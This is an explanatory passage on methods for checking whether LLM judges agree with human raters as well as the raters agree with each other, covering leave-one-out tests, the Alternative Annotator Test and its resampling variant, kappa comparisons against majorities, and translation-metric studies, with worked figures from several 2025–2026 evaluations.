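Suppose three people choose A, A and B, and the model chooses A. Setting aside either of the first two people leaves the verdicts A and B, so that person and the model each match half of them. Setting aside the third person leaves two A verdicts, and the model matches both while the person matches neither. On average, the people score 1/3 and the model 2/3. Over many comparisons, a model exactly as good as the people would get the same average as they do.

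Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test of whether a model agrees with the remaining raters at least nearly as well as the person it would replace. In experiments with six models on ten datasets, the models could sometimes replace people, and the result varied with the prompt.

The test requires the same people to judge every item, which is rare in crowd evaluations. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It resamples the items, draws at least three human verdicts for each, and replaces one of them at random with the model's verdict. It then calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and for the mixed panel. After many repetitions, the model passes if the mixed panel's alpha is reliably no more than a small margin below the all-human panel's.

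By default, the margin allows disagreement to rise by 10%. If people have an alpha of 0.3, their disagreement is 0.7, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall by 0.07, to 0.23. This is generous when people disagree a lot. With panels of three, no ties and people who are right 77% of the time, a model that is right a little over 67% of the time would pass, given enough items. If people are right 90% of the time, the model needs to be right about 87% of the time. Teams that can't accept a clearly weaker judge should choose a smaller margin.

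Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). When each model used its best prompt, they passed in 95 (47%). The outcome depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is weak evidence that a model will pass on another. Models that passed with 300 items often passed with about 100.

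### Two models scored against majorities

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a language model to act as a caregiver for simulated dementia patients. Six caregivers and four domain experts compared its responses with those of other systems. Three of the ten raters judged each of the 400 pairs and could call a tie. The model judge's verdict was based on the difference between two quality scores, and small differences counted as ties.

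Fleiss's kappa among the human judges was 0.52. The model and the human majority gave the same verdict on 81.3% of pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. On the Landis–Koch scale, which the paper uses, agreement among the humans is "moderate" and the model's agreement with their majority is "substantial".

The table above shows that a person no better than the other raters could also reach 0.64 against a majority of three. The calculation gives the same result with three equally common verdicts. The figures are therefore consistent with the model being about as good as a typical rater. The model may be somewhat better, because some comparisons were much harder than others, which lowers the score a typical rater would get. Kappa among the people was 0.78 when the other system was a small untrained model and 0.43 when it was GPT-5.4.

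The team could make a fairer comparison without new data by calculating the model's kappa with each person's verdicts and comparing the average with 0.52, or by running Omar and colleagues' test, which allows for changing raters. Song, Wu and colleagues don't claim that the model can replace people on individual pairs. In 51 of the model's 75 mismatches with the majority, people had called a tie and the model gave one side a slight edge. In the other 24, the model and the people chose opposite winners.

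A larger panel widens the gap between the two measures. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to judge AI-written arguments for banning single-use plastics. To check its judgments, they recruited 288 people online, who each chose the more persuasive argument in ten pairs from a pool of 50 pairs, with no ties allowed. Each pair therefore received about 58 verdicts.

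Two people agreed only 56.0% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118. The model matched the majority on 72.0% of pairs. The 16-point gap overstates the model's advantage, because a typical person would also match the majority more often than they match another individual. People who agree with one another 56% of the time can match a large panel's majority at most about 67% of the time on average, so the model's advantage over a typical person may be only about five points. With 50 pairs, the 95% interval around 72% runs from about 60% to 84%, which is too wide to confirm any advantage.

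Bamberger and colleagues also used a leave-one-out comparison, in which the model matched or exceeded the excluded person's agreement with the remaining people 84.1% of the time. Giving the same verdict as the excluded person counts as matching, so 50% is the wrong baseline. Two people give the same verdict 56% of the time, and if each agrees better with the remaining people on half of the other pairs, a person put in the model's place would score 78%. Someone tossing a coin would score about 66%. The 84.1% is consistent with a model at least as good as a typical participant, but the margin is much smaller than it first appears.

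Omar and colleagues recommend testing a model only if human agreement is at least 0.2, because otherwise there may be too little shared judgment for the model to reproduce. Agreement on the persuasion task is below 0.2, although its large panel offsets some of the noise.

### Judging AI safety proposals

Models don't always do as well as people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for people. The weakest models scored about 41%.

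Each model saw the proposals in both orders, and the team averaged the results. The preferred proposal therefore came first half of the time, and chance agreement is 0.50:

κ(model) = (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20

κ(people) = (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.54

This is close to a like-for-like comparison, because the correct answer for each pair came from one researcher, not a majority. To estimate human performance, the team compared that researcher's preference with scores from colleagues who had not discussed the proposals with them. The two proposals often had different reviewers, so the program drew one colleague's score for each and checked which was higher. Baig and colleagues think this slightly underestimates human performance, because reviewers use the scoring scale differently. But the estimate leaves out ties and covers only 85 pairs. Counting the other seven as coin tosses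 would lower it to about 75%, which is still well above the model.

The human kappa of 0.54 applies only to the pairs the team kept. Ten researchers originally scored 135 proposals, and their preferences matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, little better than chance. The team then had researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Agreement was 68% among the revised preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. The benchmark also excludes pairs with a gap of less than two points on a five-point scale.

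On the original, unfiltered preferences, the human kappa would have been about 0.06, and a model choosing at random would have nearly matched it. A human kappa that low is a very easy target for a model judge. Filtering made the labels more reliable and also set a meaningful standard, which the models did not meet.

### When there is no human kappa to compare

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 openly available models as judges of replies to hateful messages, using three prompting methods and four measures of quality, for a total of 144 configurations. In direct comparisons of two replies to the same message, the highest kappa with experts was 0.245 (interval 0.198 to 0.301), from Qwen 2.5 72B judging whether replies made coherent arguments. No configuration got beyond "fair" on the Landis–Koch scale.

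Whether 0.245 is a poor result depends on how often the experts would agree with one another on the same pairs. The best model would be close to human level if their kappa were 0.3, but far behind if it were 0.7.

The experts had scored each reply separately rather than comparing replies directly, and the researchers counted the higher-scoring reply as preferred and equal scores as a tie. About 95% of the coherence scores were 1 or 2 out of 5, so half of the pairs became ties. When the researchers derived Qwen's preferences from separate scores in the same way, its kappa rose from 0.245 to 0.353. The way researchers collect verdicts can therefore matter as much as the choice of model, and a fair human yardstick has to come from the same procedure as the model's verdicts.

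Kappa between human judges can't be calculated for some datasets because no two people answered the same question about the same pair. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,576 human verdicts on where to place an advertisement in an AI answer, with only one verdict for each of six questions about each comparison. So the researchers split the data into random halves and checked whether both halves gave the four ad positions similar overall scores. Reliability was 0.975 when the ads were labeled and 0.966 when they weren't. These figures describe averages over many verdicts, and the researchers say they are not a ceiling for human performance on single comparisons.

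### Translation metrics against human raters

Machine translation used automatic judges, called metrics, long before LLM judges existed. WMT ranks these metrics by how well their scores agree with human ratings, but for years the rankings did not include human raters. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) added them in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, using test sets from 2020 and 2022 to 2024.

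They treated one set of detailed human error annotations as the correct answer and scored both the metrics and other human raters against it. Using the same reference for both avoids the majority problem. They also kept only the sentences and passages for which they could form completely separate groups of raters. Otherwise, the same person could have helped produce both the correct answer and the human score, which would have inflated human agreement.

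Human evaluators did not consistently outperform the metrics. In the 2020 English-to-German data, a human evaluator ranked first, matching the reference's ordering of translations of the same text 58.9% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the best metric. For English to Spanish in 2024, the best metric scored 69.2% and the human evaluator 63.8%. In the 2023 and 2024 data, most human evaluators ranked below several metrics.

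Proietti and colleagues nevertheless consider it premature to claim that metrics have reached human level:

- The measure behind these percentages may favour metrics, which give finely graded scores, over people, who use a few fixed values.
- Some of the human annotations may be poor. In the 2023 English-to-German data, most human evaluators fell into the same group as BLEU, an old metric that counts matching words and phrases.
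- The test may be too easy. A metric that looked only at fluency, ignoring the source text, did about as well as the human evaluator in 2024 at ranking systems.
- A metric can learn the habits of the particular people who produced the reference. It will then agree with them more than another careful rater does, without being a better judge of translation.

The last objection applies to any LLM judge tuned on judgments from the same raters who later test it. Leaving one rater out doesn't solve this if the model has already learned from all of them. Evaluators need verdicts from raters whose judgments weren't used to choose or train the model.

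### Models that agree with each other

Another common check is to compare the judge with a second model. High agreement between the two shows that they apply similar standards, but people may apply different ones.

In the counterspeech study, OLMo 2 32B agreed more with other models than with the experts. When judging coherence, its kappa was 0.764 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.214 with the experts. On whether a reply was suitable to post without editing, its kappa with Qwen 2.5 72B was 0.746, but both models had kappas of about −0.01 with the experts. Averaged over all the prompts and quality measures, OLMo's kappa was 0.39 with the other models and 0.11 with the experts.

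Models from different companies can also agree closely. Song, Wu and colleagues had a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model check the same 2,000 dialogues for safety violations. The models disagreed on 47, and kappa was 0.87. The researchers used this as evidence that the Qwen model, which had guided the training, wasn't applying standards peculiar to its own family. The result supports that claim, but it doesn't show that either model was right about safety. A kappa of 0.87 with 47 disagreements implies that each model flagged roughly 10% of the dialogues. In the main evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 found violations in 2.1% of the same caregiver model's dialogues. If the published figures are correct, the two models that agreed closely flagged violations about five times as often as Claude did.

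Low agreement between models is more informative, because it means at least some of them disagree with people. Ai and colleagues tested eight leading models on the advertising comparisons and found little agreement among them after correcting for chance. Even the most stable models reversed about a quarter of their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A much smaller model, trained on some of the human verdicts, predicted the remaining ones better than any of the eight. The human verdicts therefore had a consistent pattern that the leading models missed, so noise in the human data can't fully explain their poor results.
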